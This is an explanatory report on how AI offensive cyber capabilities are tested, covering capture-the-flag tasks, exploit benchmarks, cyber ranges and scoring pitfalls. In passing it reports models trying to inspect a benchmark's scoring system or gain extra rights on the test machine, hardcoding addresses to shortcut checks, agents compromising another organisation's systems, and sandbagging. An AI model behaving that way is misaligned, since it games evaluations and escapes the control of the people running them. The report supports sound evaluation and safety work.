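# Human-validated evaluation of AI offensive cyber capabilities

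## What is tested, and what people have to check

Evaluations of offensive cyber capability measure how well an AI model can find flaws in software, use them to break into computer systems, and carry an attack through a network. AI developers, security firms, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run them, usually to judge how much harm a model could do if misused and what protection it needs before many people can use it. A program can start hundreds of test runs and score most of them, but people with security expertise build the tests, and people have to work out whether a score means what it appears to mean.

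*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two real cases of misuse that the developer Anthropic investigated. Early in 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text, to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November Anthropic was describing an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations. AI supplied skill in the first case and labour in the second, and evaluators try to measure both.

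### The basic terms

A hypothetical town library has a website where members reserve study rooms. Its programmers made visitors log in but forgot to check that each visitor sees only their own reservations. That oversight is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should prevent. An *exploit* is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden ability, in this case a short script that fetches a stranger's reservation. Finding the flaw and writing the script are separate achievements, and on a well-built target, getting from the first to the second can take a lot of work. If the library's programmers don't know about the flaw when someone finds it, it is called a *zero-day* because they have had zero days to fix it.

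To turn this into a test, an evaluator could copy the website onto an isolated computer and hide a meaningless string of characters, the flag, in a made-up member's reservation. A model that returns the string has solved a *capture-the-flag task*, a self-contained security puzzle like those used in competitions between human teams. A program can score the answer by comparing two strings, so no person has to check it. A *cyber range* is a larger test environment, a simulated network in which an attack can run over many steps. The library's range would hold the public website, the librarians' computers and the server with the membership records, and the model would have to get from one to the next.

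A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness*, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget. It runs the commands the model writes, passes back the output, and ends the run when the time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) run out. A good harness also saves a *transcript*, the full record of the model's messages and actions, which is where anyone who later wants to know how a run succeeded will start.

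### The stages of an attack

A single exploit rarely gets an attacker what they want. They usually need a sequence of steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies spell out this chain when they decide which threats to test for. In outline, the chain begins with reconnaissance, which means learning what the target runs and who works there. The next step is entry, which at the library could be through a flaw in the website or a password tricked out of a librarian. The attacker now has a foothold with few rights and looks for a way to gain an administrator's privileges. They can then move through the network, from the web server to the office computers and on to the records. The last stage is the objective, such as copying the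 membership list or locking the library out of it.

A model can complete a multi-stage attack much less often than it gets through any single stage. If it gets through each of four independent stages 80% of the time, it completes about 41% of its attacks (0.8⁴). At 95% per stage, it completes about 81%. Real stages are not independent, since a model that cannot handle one kind of obstacle will tend to meet it again, but the arithmetic explains why good scores on separate puzzles are weak evidence of how a model will do on whole operations, and why scores on whole operations can jump when the underlying skill has risen only modestly.

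### Four questions about a model

"Can the model hack?" is too vague to test, so evaluators split it into at least four questions. These differ in what the model receives at the start and in what counts as success.

| Question | What the evaluator provides | What counts as success at the library |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find a flaw? | The website's code, with no hint | A correct report that members can read one another's reservations |
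| Can it exploit a flaw? | The code and a description of the flaw | A working script that fetches a stranger's reservation |
| Can it complete an operation alone? | A starting point in the simulated network and a goal | A copy of the membership list, with no human help on the way |
| Can it help a person? | Volunteers, some with the model and some without | More of the volunteers with the model succeed, or they succeed sooner |

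Tests of different cyber skills can give different results for the same model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a Chinese model, reports exploit development separately from simulated attacks on a network. Its exploit benchmark gives the model a vulnerability to start with, so a high score does not show whether the model would have found the flaw unaided.

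Testing how much a model helps people requires a different kind of study, one that measures *uplift*, or how much better people perform an attack task with the model than without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the comparison should be with people who have the usual alternatives, such as a search engine. A model that fails alone may still give a lot of uplift, because a person can supply the one correction it needs. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, saw something like this when they entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in live hacking contests for the research group Palisade. In some cases they pasted a puzzle into ChatGPT, got a solution that did not work, and got a working one as soon as they showed the model the error message. The help was slight, since a harness could have passed the message along, but evaluators still have to account for such help when they claim that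 a model acted "on its own".

Evaluators also choose which version of a model to test. According to the Forum, developers often test before adding any safety measures, to see the most the model can do, then again with the safeguards on, and once more close to release. In late 2026, AISI tested two OpenAI models against its hardest range with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. The distinction mattered less for Kimi K3, whose safeguards, NIST reports, did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or attack operations.

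### Three things to verify

Before any run, somebody has to check that the task is solvable, demands the ability it is meant to measure, and has no unintended shortcut. If the evaluator at the library left a second copy of the flag on a public help page, every model would pass and the scores would be worthless. If the reservation holding the flag never loaded, every model would fail, and a careless reader would conclude that none of them could exploit the flaw. Expert builders make such mistakes too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start in AISI's hardest range, which it went on to solve in all 12 of its attempts. Such an error doesn't invalidate the rest of the attack, but it means the result applies to an attacker who starts a little further inside the network than the designers intended.

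After a run, people have to check whether its success was genuine. A *spurious success* is a run that the scoring program counts as a success although the model did not show the ability being tested. This may happen even when the task has no flaws. If a puzzle's published solution was in the model's training data, the model can return the flag from memory without solving the puzzle. A program that compares strings gives that run the same score as a real solution. The Frontier Model Forum lists exposure to public solutions among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests. Reworr and colleagues addressed this by using live contests, for which the organisers had written new puzzles that were not yet published. Where that is impossible, someone has to read the transcript.

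Scores can also understate what a model can do. A *missed capability* is an ability the model has but the test failed to bring out, because of a clumsy harness, a small budget, a refusal or a broken task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that staff spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools in one leading model's harness. The success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. Their best harness also needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used to reach a 25% success rate. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, and much weaker when nobody has tried hard to help it succeed.

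The remaining check applies when the target is real software and the model claims to have found a flaw at a particular place in it. The claim is a *candidate finding* until somebody confirms it. *Triage* means reproducing the finding, deciding whether it is real and rating its severity. For example, a model might report that the library's site exposes reservations, and a reviewer might then discover that another part of the program blocks the request before any data leaves the server. The report is then a *false positive*, a candidate finding that is not a real vulnerability. The *confirmed share* is the number of confirmed findings divided by the number that people reviewed. If a model files 40 reports and reviewers check ten and confirm eight, the confirmed share is 80%, but that figure is weak evidence about the other 30 unless the reviewers picked their ten at random.

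"False positive" is ambiguous because, in statistics, it can mean any "yes" that should have been a "no". People use it for a flawed vulnerability report, a run wrongly scored as a success, and a false alarm from a monitoring program. AISI's report uses it for monitors meant to catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model during a test. These monitors sometimes mistake a genuine error for a deliberate one. Each kind of false positive needs a different check, because triage will not expose a memorised flag, and reading a transcript may not settle whether a bug in a large program is real.

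### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first, and they have the easiest access to versions without safeguards. They have also committed to this testing. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Most of these frameworks set a level of ability that requires stronger protection.

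AISI, founded in 2023, tests AI systems for the British government. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems, and the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. It aims to inform ministers and to help companies fix weaknesses before their systems spread. It consults the National Cyber Security Centre when it builds cyber ranges, and it brings in private firms for specialist work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that two of them, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced part of its set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks.

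AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carried out the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI in July 2026 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Critics quoted in the story fear that political pressure could soften its findings, while others think that closeness to the White House might bring it money and attention. The administration has also drawn up voluntary tests of hacking ability for the most advanced American models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that the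 administration finalised the tests in August but did not immediately disclose the metrics or how it would report results, and outsiders cannot check the tests without that information.

### From quizzes to networks

The simplest cyber tests were multiple-choice and open questions about security. They are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but a model can correctly describe a flaw and still be unable to exploit it. Capture-the-flag tasks require a model to act, and at first they were difficult for even the best models. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. Two years later they averaged 50%, and one had completed some expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience. In the autumn of 2025 GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of one of the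 year's hardest contests. By May 2026, according to The Decoder's report of AISI's figures, GPT-5.5 was solving 71.4% of the expert tasks and 99% of those one level below.

Evaluators had also begun to use known bugs in real software, but those tests became too easy as well. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater has a commercial interest in this claim because his firm sells AI hacking services, but AISI's numbers also suggest that the tests have become too easy.

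Ranges stayed difficult for models a little longer. AISI's December 2025 report said that models struggled with attacks in several stages. On one range with nine flags, they were getting better at capturing the easiest of the first three but seldom captured the other two. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. A newer Mythos then cleared every attack simulation AISI had at the time, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports. AISI built harder ranges, and by December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI notes that its ranges had generally lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm.

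With each of these moves, evaluators knew less of the answer in advance. A quiz writer knows the right answer, and a puzzle builder knows where the flag is and how to reach it. In a range with no planted route, the builders know the goal but have to learn from the runs how a model got there. In real software, nobody knows beforehand whether there is a flaw to find. Experts therefore do more of their work after the run, interpreting transcripts or reproducing candidate findings, and they have to be able to follow what the model did. Reworr and colleagues expect fewer people to be able to do this as models approach superhuman skill.

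## Choosing tasks that a program can score

Nobody can carefully read the transcripts of several thousand runs, so evaluators prefer tasks where success leaves evidence a program can check. This excludes much of what real attackers do, and the tasks that are easiest to score are often the least realistic.

### How automatic scoring works

The simplest evidence is a flag, like the one hidden in the library's reservations. If a program generates a new flag before each run, the model cannot have memorised it.

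Another method uses two copies of the target, one vulnerable and one patched. An input that crashes the first but not the second has almost certainly triggered the vulnerability. A program can also test for part of an attack, for example by hiding a random number in memory that should be inaccessible and checking whether the model's exploit can return it.

Such checks take seconds and can establish whether something forbidden happened. People still have to determine how it happened, whether the target had its normal protections, and whether a task that every model failed was possible. The amount of work depends on the kind of target.

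| Target | What the evaluator knows beforehand | What a program can score | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws, repaired some time ago | Where the flaw is, and often how to exploit it | Progress towards a working exploit | Whether the model remembered a published solution |
| Recent flaws, disclosed after the model's training data ends | Where the flaw is, but often not whether anyone can exploit it | Progress towards a working exploit | Whether a failure means that the task was impossible |
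| Current products with nothing planted | Only the goal | Whether the model reached the goal | How hard the task was, and what partial progress is worth |

### From a crash to a working exploit

Many tests built on known vulnerabilities only require a model to reproduce them. *CyberGym* (2025), for example, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of the vulnerability and the unpatched code, and it succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the vulnerability, which usually crashes the program.

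A crash shows that the flaw exists and that an outsider can reach it. Suppose the library's website crashes whenever a visitor enters a name 10,000 letters long. The visitor still can't read anyone's reservations. To do that, they would have to turn the crash into control over what the program does next. Modern software has several layers of defence that make this difficult, and some crashes never lead to an exploit.

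*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get between the two, using 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and Edge. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of them, even though the patches are public, which suggests how difficult the task is. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch and ordinary debugging tools. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action.

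Programs check for 16 capabilities, which fall into five tiers. The first two tiers are reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. The third is gaining some control inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain the damage. The fourth is gaining abilities outside the sandbox, and the fifth is running code of the attacker's choice. The table covers five of the nine models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier on in at least one of three attempts.

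| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Abilities outside the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had stopped at triggering the flaw, Mythos Preview would have beaten GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27. On the last step, it won by 18 to 0. The first column measures very little, because a model given the repair can see from it where the faulty code is. Some repairs also include a test that reveals a little more.

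A test that scores only crashes can also miss real flaws. Errors in V8's compiler often make it produce wrong code without crashing, and Lee and Brumley found that their checks for whether a flaw had been triggered seldom caught these errors. Mythos Preview still exploited three flaws of this type to run its own code.

The checks for the higher tiers run each submission three times, with the memory rearranged and new secrets each time, and give credit only if all three runs succeed. Lee and Brumley accept that an exploit that works two times out of three gets no credit, because the rule defeats a common shortcut in which the model finds a memory address and writes it into its program as a constant. An audit program checked 615 runs and found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. It also raised 19 serious warnings about models that tried to inspect the scoring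 system or gain extra rights on the test machine, and those attempts failed too. Lee and Brumley used the audit to decide where to look, and spot-checked transcripts by hand.

Even with checks this strict, the total depends on how evaluators count. Mythos Preview's 18 comes from runs with the same plain harness as every other model. The number fell to 16 when the harness also sent reminders, for instance to keep going or to wrap up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, combines the two conditions and reports 21. Other models' results changed more with reminders. GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, with many more of its runs ending early because of connection failures. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in either condition, but did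 so on one flaw with Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

These results are for exploits on one fixed version of V8 in a laboratory. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit would still work on a slightly different version or get past security software, and they warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

### Which flaw did the model use?

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers many more targets. It has 898 patched vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. It can get the newly generated flag only by running code with privileges it should not have.

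Capturing the flag proves that the model broke in, but not which flaw it used, and old software usually has more than one. Wang and colleagues therefore had another AI model judge, from the transcript of each run that captured a flag, whether the exploit used the vulnerability named in the task. A run counts as a success only if it captures the flag and passes this check. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and had 157 successes. In the other 69 cases, it broke in without using the named vulnerability.

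| Model | Flags captured | Successes by the intended flaw | Successes that survived standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 captured nearly the same number of flags, but Mythos Preview had almost a third more intended successes. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, captured more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 but had fewer intended successes. For the last column, Wang and colleagues switched on common protections and reran the tasks each model had solved. Mythos Preview broke 25% of the targets when measured by flags, 17% when measured by intended successes, and 5% with the protections on. The 5% is a minimum, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks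 that Mythos Preview had failed.

A company that wants to rank its unrepaired flaws by danger should use the intended successes, because it needs to know whether a model can exploit each particular flaw. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the flags, because a model that gets in through a different flaw has still broken in. Wang and colleagues regard these alternative routes as an important sign of ability. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. But a model's training data may describe other flaws in old software, so it would be wrong to treat all 69 of Mythos Preview's alternative routes as discoveries.

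Mythos Preview's count of 157 successes also depends on the judge. Two authors independently labelled a sample of transcripts and dropped one that neither could decide, leaving 58. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, wrongly accepting two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag, and people settled the disagreements in 19 of 313 cases. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out. At the error rate in the sample, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have used an unrelated flaw, which would barely affect its lead, although 28 cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

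Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, so the comparison between models is slightly less controlled.

Failures in ExploitGym are harder to interpret than successes. The benchmark does not have a working exploit for every task, so some may be impossible. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. When Mythos Preview had six hours per task instead of two, it kept finding new exploits well after the two-hour mark, so at least some failures in the main test were on tasks that the model could have solved with more time.

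### Memorised and exhausted tests

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench within four months of the benchmark's publication. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that score and gives 78.5% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adds that Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI ran these tests without the public version's safeguards.

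OpenAI's percentages are average scores across the flaws. Each flaw's score is the share of the 16 capabilities that the model showed over five attempts, or 100% if the model ran code of its choice even once. A model that showed eight capabilities on every flaw and never completed an exploit would score 50%. Sol's 78.5% is therefore not the share of flaws it exploited, and it is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. Astra's 100% does mean that it ran code of its choice on every task.

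Astra may not have worked out all the exploits for itself, because the flaws in ExploitBench are public and experts have written about how to exploit some of them. Lee and Brumley varied the secrets and memory layouts so that a model could not paste in a published answer that relies on fixed addresses. In the transcripts, they saw models recalling general techniques, much as a human expert would, but they did not claim to have ruled out memorisation altogether.

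OpenAI suspects that memorisation inflated Astra's score, and describes one task on which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench's final check tests whether the model's code ran, regardless of which flaw it exploited, so somebody had to read the transcript to discover what Astra had done. Lee and Brumley had argued against using a model as judge, because a judge can be biased or inconsistent, and they believed that their checks made it unnecessary to test separately how the model had succeeded.

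Scoring programs also make mistakes. SEC-bench Pro, another test built on known browser flaws, has a public program meant to check whether a submission triggers the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the program could not do this accurately, which artificially capped scores. OpenAI reported the problem to the maintainer and used a second AI agent to examine each submission.

To find out how much of Astra's ability carried over to flaws it could not have read about, OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. It is tempting to put the whole fall from 100% to 39% down to memorisation, but several other things changed at the same time:

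- The new test is about running code, in V8 and in official releases of Chrome, whereas the old one gave marks for partial progress.
- OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable under the test's conditions, so nobody knows what the highest possible score is.
- 39% of 20 is 7.8, so the score cannot be a plain count of the flaws that Astra exploited at least once. If it is an average over attempts, it is a harsher measure than the best of five.
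- The limit of 300 turns held Sol back. With looser limits it scored 11.5%, about twice as much.

The comparison between the two models is more informative than the fall. Both attempted the same 20 flaws, and Astra did several times better than even Sol's higher score, so remembering old write-ups does not fully explain its advantage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update from shortly before the launch, reports that Astra also discovered two zero-days during this test and used them in an exploit. This test, too, therefore sometimes measured something other than skill with the assigned flaw.

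On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. These scores are for a revised set of 869 tasks with no time limit, so they are not comparable with Mythos Preview's 17% from May. The revised version keeps the test environment offline to prevent cheating and make it harder for a model to escape. OpenAI had reason to be careful because agents working on ExploitGym had earlier compromised another organisation's systems.

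Once models can solve nearly every task in a test, it can no longer show whether the next model is better. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and the public benchmark CVE-Bench for this reason. New tasks may not help for long. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI adopted for Astra, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Its designers wrote the 19 programs privately so that no model could have seen them. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, so the test had little room left to measure improvement when OpenAI first reported it. OpenAI has since reported evaluations of another model in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

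Tests built from recent flaws also go out of date. Once a model's training data covers the summer of 2026, OpenAI's 20 flaws become known flaws, and someone has to choose and set up new ones. OpenAI's test is also internal, so outsiders cannot easily check it or run it on other companies' models.

### Current products with nothing planted

The security firm Irregular has tried to avoid memorisation by testing models on products in use today. Its *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on real phones, databases, browsers and other software, mostly in current versions. The model starts from a fixed position and has a fixed goal, such as reading a phone's contacts from a web page. Nobody has planted a flaw or told the model where to look. A hidden flag or similar marker shows whether it reached the goal. Irregular separately labels the challenges that use older versions with known flaws.

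In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges into four levels of predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly better, and it found several zero-days that Sol had missed. The difficulty levels look less convincing, because Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The challenges have no known solution, so Irregular has to estimate their difficulty from such things as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the product. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* sets out a scoring system that the firm uses for these estimates,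 and calls it a framework for judgement, not an objective score. Irregular revises its estimates after seeing what the models do, and says people should read the results across the whole set.

There were only seven Elite challenges. A model that can solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so solving none of them is only weak evidence of a limit. Irregular also reports no successful attack on any fully hardened target.

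In one successful attempt, Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. A program could confirm this result. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally contains this kind of attack. Against an ordinary installation, Astra would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Reporting only that Astra exploited the browser would therefore overstate what it did.

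OpenAI's specialists had a similar experience. They had up to 64 copies of Astra work together to attack a browser, under a rule that the specialists could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the specialists then determined that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They had Astra adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours, and OpenAI reports that the final exploit escaped the sandbox. This is in some tension with Irregular's finding that Astra never beat a fully hardened target. However, the two tests used different targets and probably very different amounts of effort, so Irregular's result cannot show what Astra would do with 64 copies and 41 hours.

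Real products also change while evaluators are testing them. In Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. On the later set it solved 34 of 226, or 15%. The difference may come partly from the new challenges and partly from flaws that had become public in the meantime. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same version of the set and at the same time. Comparing Astra's 86 with Sol's earlier 19 would have overstated the improvement.

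Even when the target runs current software, a model may not have to discover a flaw unaided. In one run, Sol looked through the target's public source code and noticed a repair that the maintainers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the installed version still had the flaw, and captured the flag about five hours after the repair appeared. Users had to wait four days for the next release. Real attackers can do the same as Sol, so the result was useful, but the flaw was not a zero-day because the maintainers already knew about it.

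### Repeatable scores or realistic targets

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide how much realism to pay for. ExploitBench is fairly cheap: three attempts by Mythos Preview at all 41 flaws cost about $25,000, an average of $204 per run, and most other models cost far less. With enough access to the models, the whole set takes a few hours, and anyone can repeat it because the code is public. A test like this will often be enough to show whether a new model is better than the last one at building exploits, as long as the flaws are recent and the best models still fail some of them.

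FrontierCyber needs racks of phones and a way to reset them after every run. Irregular scores runs with programs wherever success can be verified on the target itself, and uses a model to help sort through the transcripts. Experts still have to interpret partial findings and attacks that nobody anticipated, and the model is calibrated against their grading. Irregular also has to report each zero-day to the product's makers, which limits what it can publish. Once a zero-day is public, the challenge no longer tests discovery in the same way.

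Most evaluators will want both automatic tests and expert-led attacks. OpenAI used both when it decided that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk. The automatic tests let it compare Astra with Sol on hundreds of tasks. The claim about well-protected systems depended much more on a few long attacks, including the one on the browser. In that attack, it took a specialist to notice that the first version was missing some of the browser's defences.

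## Testing a whole attack in a simulated network

An attacker who breaks into a browser controls one person's computer, but what they want is usually on another machine. Cyber ranges are simulated networks used to test whether a model can get from one to the other. A range's builders decide where the model starts, how well each machine is protected and whether anyone is watching, and those decisions affect what can be concluded from a completed attack.

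### Why separate tasks are not enough

A capture-the-flag task gives the model the problem, but in an attack on the library's network, the model would first have to find it. It might come across a password in the first hour and have to remember it until the tenth, when it first becomes useful. It would also have to choose which computer to try next, recognise a dead end, and deal with its own mistakes, such as locking an account that it needed later.

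According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a set of simulated attacks, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. Similarly, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but completed a simulated attack on a company network in only three of ten attempts.

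Scores on single tasks can overstate or understate the risk of real operations. Irregular concludes that they understate it, but the failures it describes suggest the opposite, since a model that passes the tasks but cannot combine them is less dangerous than its scores imply. Irregular could still be right about some models, because a real network often has several ways in and lets an attacker try again. A model that fails at one obstacle half the time may still reach its goal by another route.

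### How experts build and score a range

Builders first invent an organisation, deciding what it does, which computers it has, who may log in to what, and what an attacker would want from it. Irregular bases these decisions on real incidents. It works out the choices the attackers faced and arranges them in an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker needs to advance at each point. It then builds a new network that presents similar choices, so a model cannot succeed just by remembering the original incident.

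The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI design and build its ranges, according to an AISI testimonial on the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. SpecterOps also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and can host many copies of a range at once.

Each run needs a clean copy of the simulated network. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that used the progress another model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a warning to companies that only partly clean up after an attack. In a simulated network, traces of an earlier run could help the next model in the same way and make it look more capable than it is.

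The simplest score is whether the model reached the final objective. In The Last Ones, the AISI range that Mythos Preview completed three times, the objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. Models that fail all get the same score, however far they got, so AISI also counts the steps each model completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that reuses AISI's data, describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

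The steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of them has not necessarily done half the work. Counting steps also works best when the model follows the route the builders planned, because a model that found a shortcut to the database could reach the objective with many steps undone. When the builders have not planted a route, they have no ready-made list of steps to count.

### Choices that make a range easier or harder

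Two ranges with the same computers can give very different results, depending on how the evaluators set them up:

- Starting access: the model may begin outside the network, inside it with an ordinary employee's account, or somewhere in between. If it starts inside, the test does not show whether it could have broken in.
- Tools: for The Last Ones, AISI gave models Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing programs, along with some additional software. The harness was a standard one.
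- Token budget: AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the 2.5 million it uses to compare models on short tasks. The harness condenses the earlier part of a long run so that the model can keep going.
- Number of runs: a model that succeeds once in ten attempts will often look incapable if it gets only three.
- Planted routes: a deliberate weakness guarantees that the range is solvable, but it also means that the defences have a hole that somebody wanted the model to find.
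- Defensive software: programs on each computer can block suspicious actions or record them for somebody to investigate.
- Active defenders: people or AI agents can respond to an attack while it is under way, for example by disconnecting a computer or cancelling a stolen password.
- Penalties for raising alerts: evaluators can end a run when the model sets off an alarm, deduct points, or ignore it. If they ignore it, the model has no reason to be quiet, so a noisy attack does not show that the model was incapable of a quiet one.

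The token budget is one of the easiest of these to change. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would have done better with more.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

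The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The table gives results from AISI's April evaluation and later report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which covers GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
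|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 0 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was less consistent than its average suggests, because most of its lead came from the three attempts that completed the whole attack. If each of those counts as 32 steps, its seven failed attempts averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

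A model has to be very reliable to finish a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing three attempts in ten would require a success rate of about 96% per step, and completing six in ten would require about 98%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have needed only a modest improvement to double its completions. Both versions had the same name, and AISI points out that its estimate of what the best models can do may change without any new release. Readers therefore need to know which version was tested as well as the model's name.

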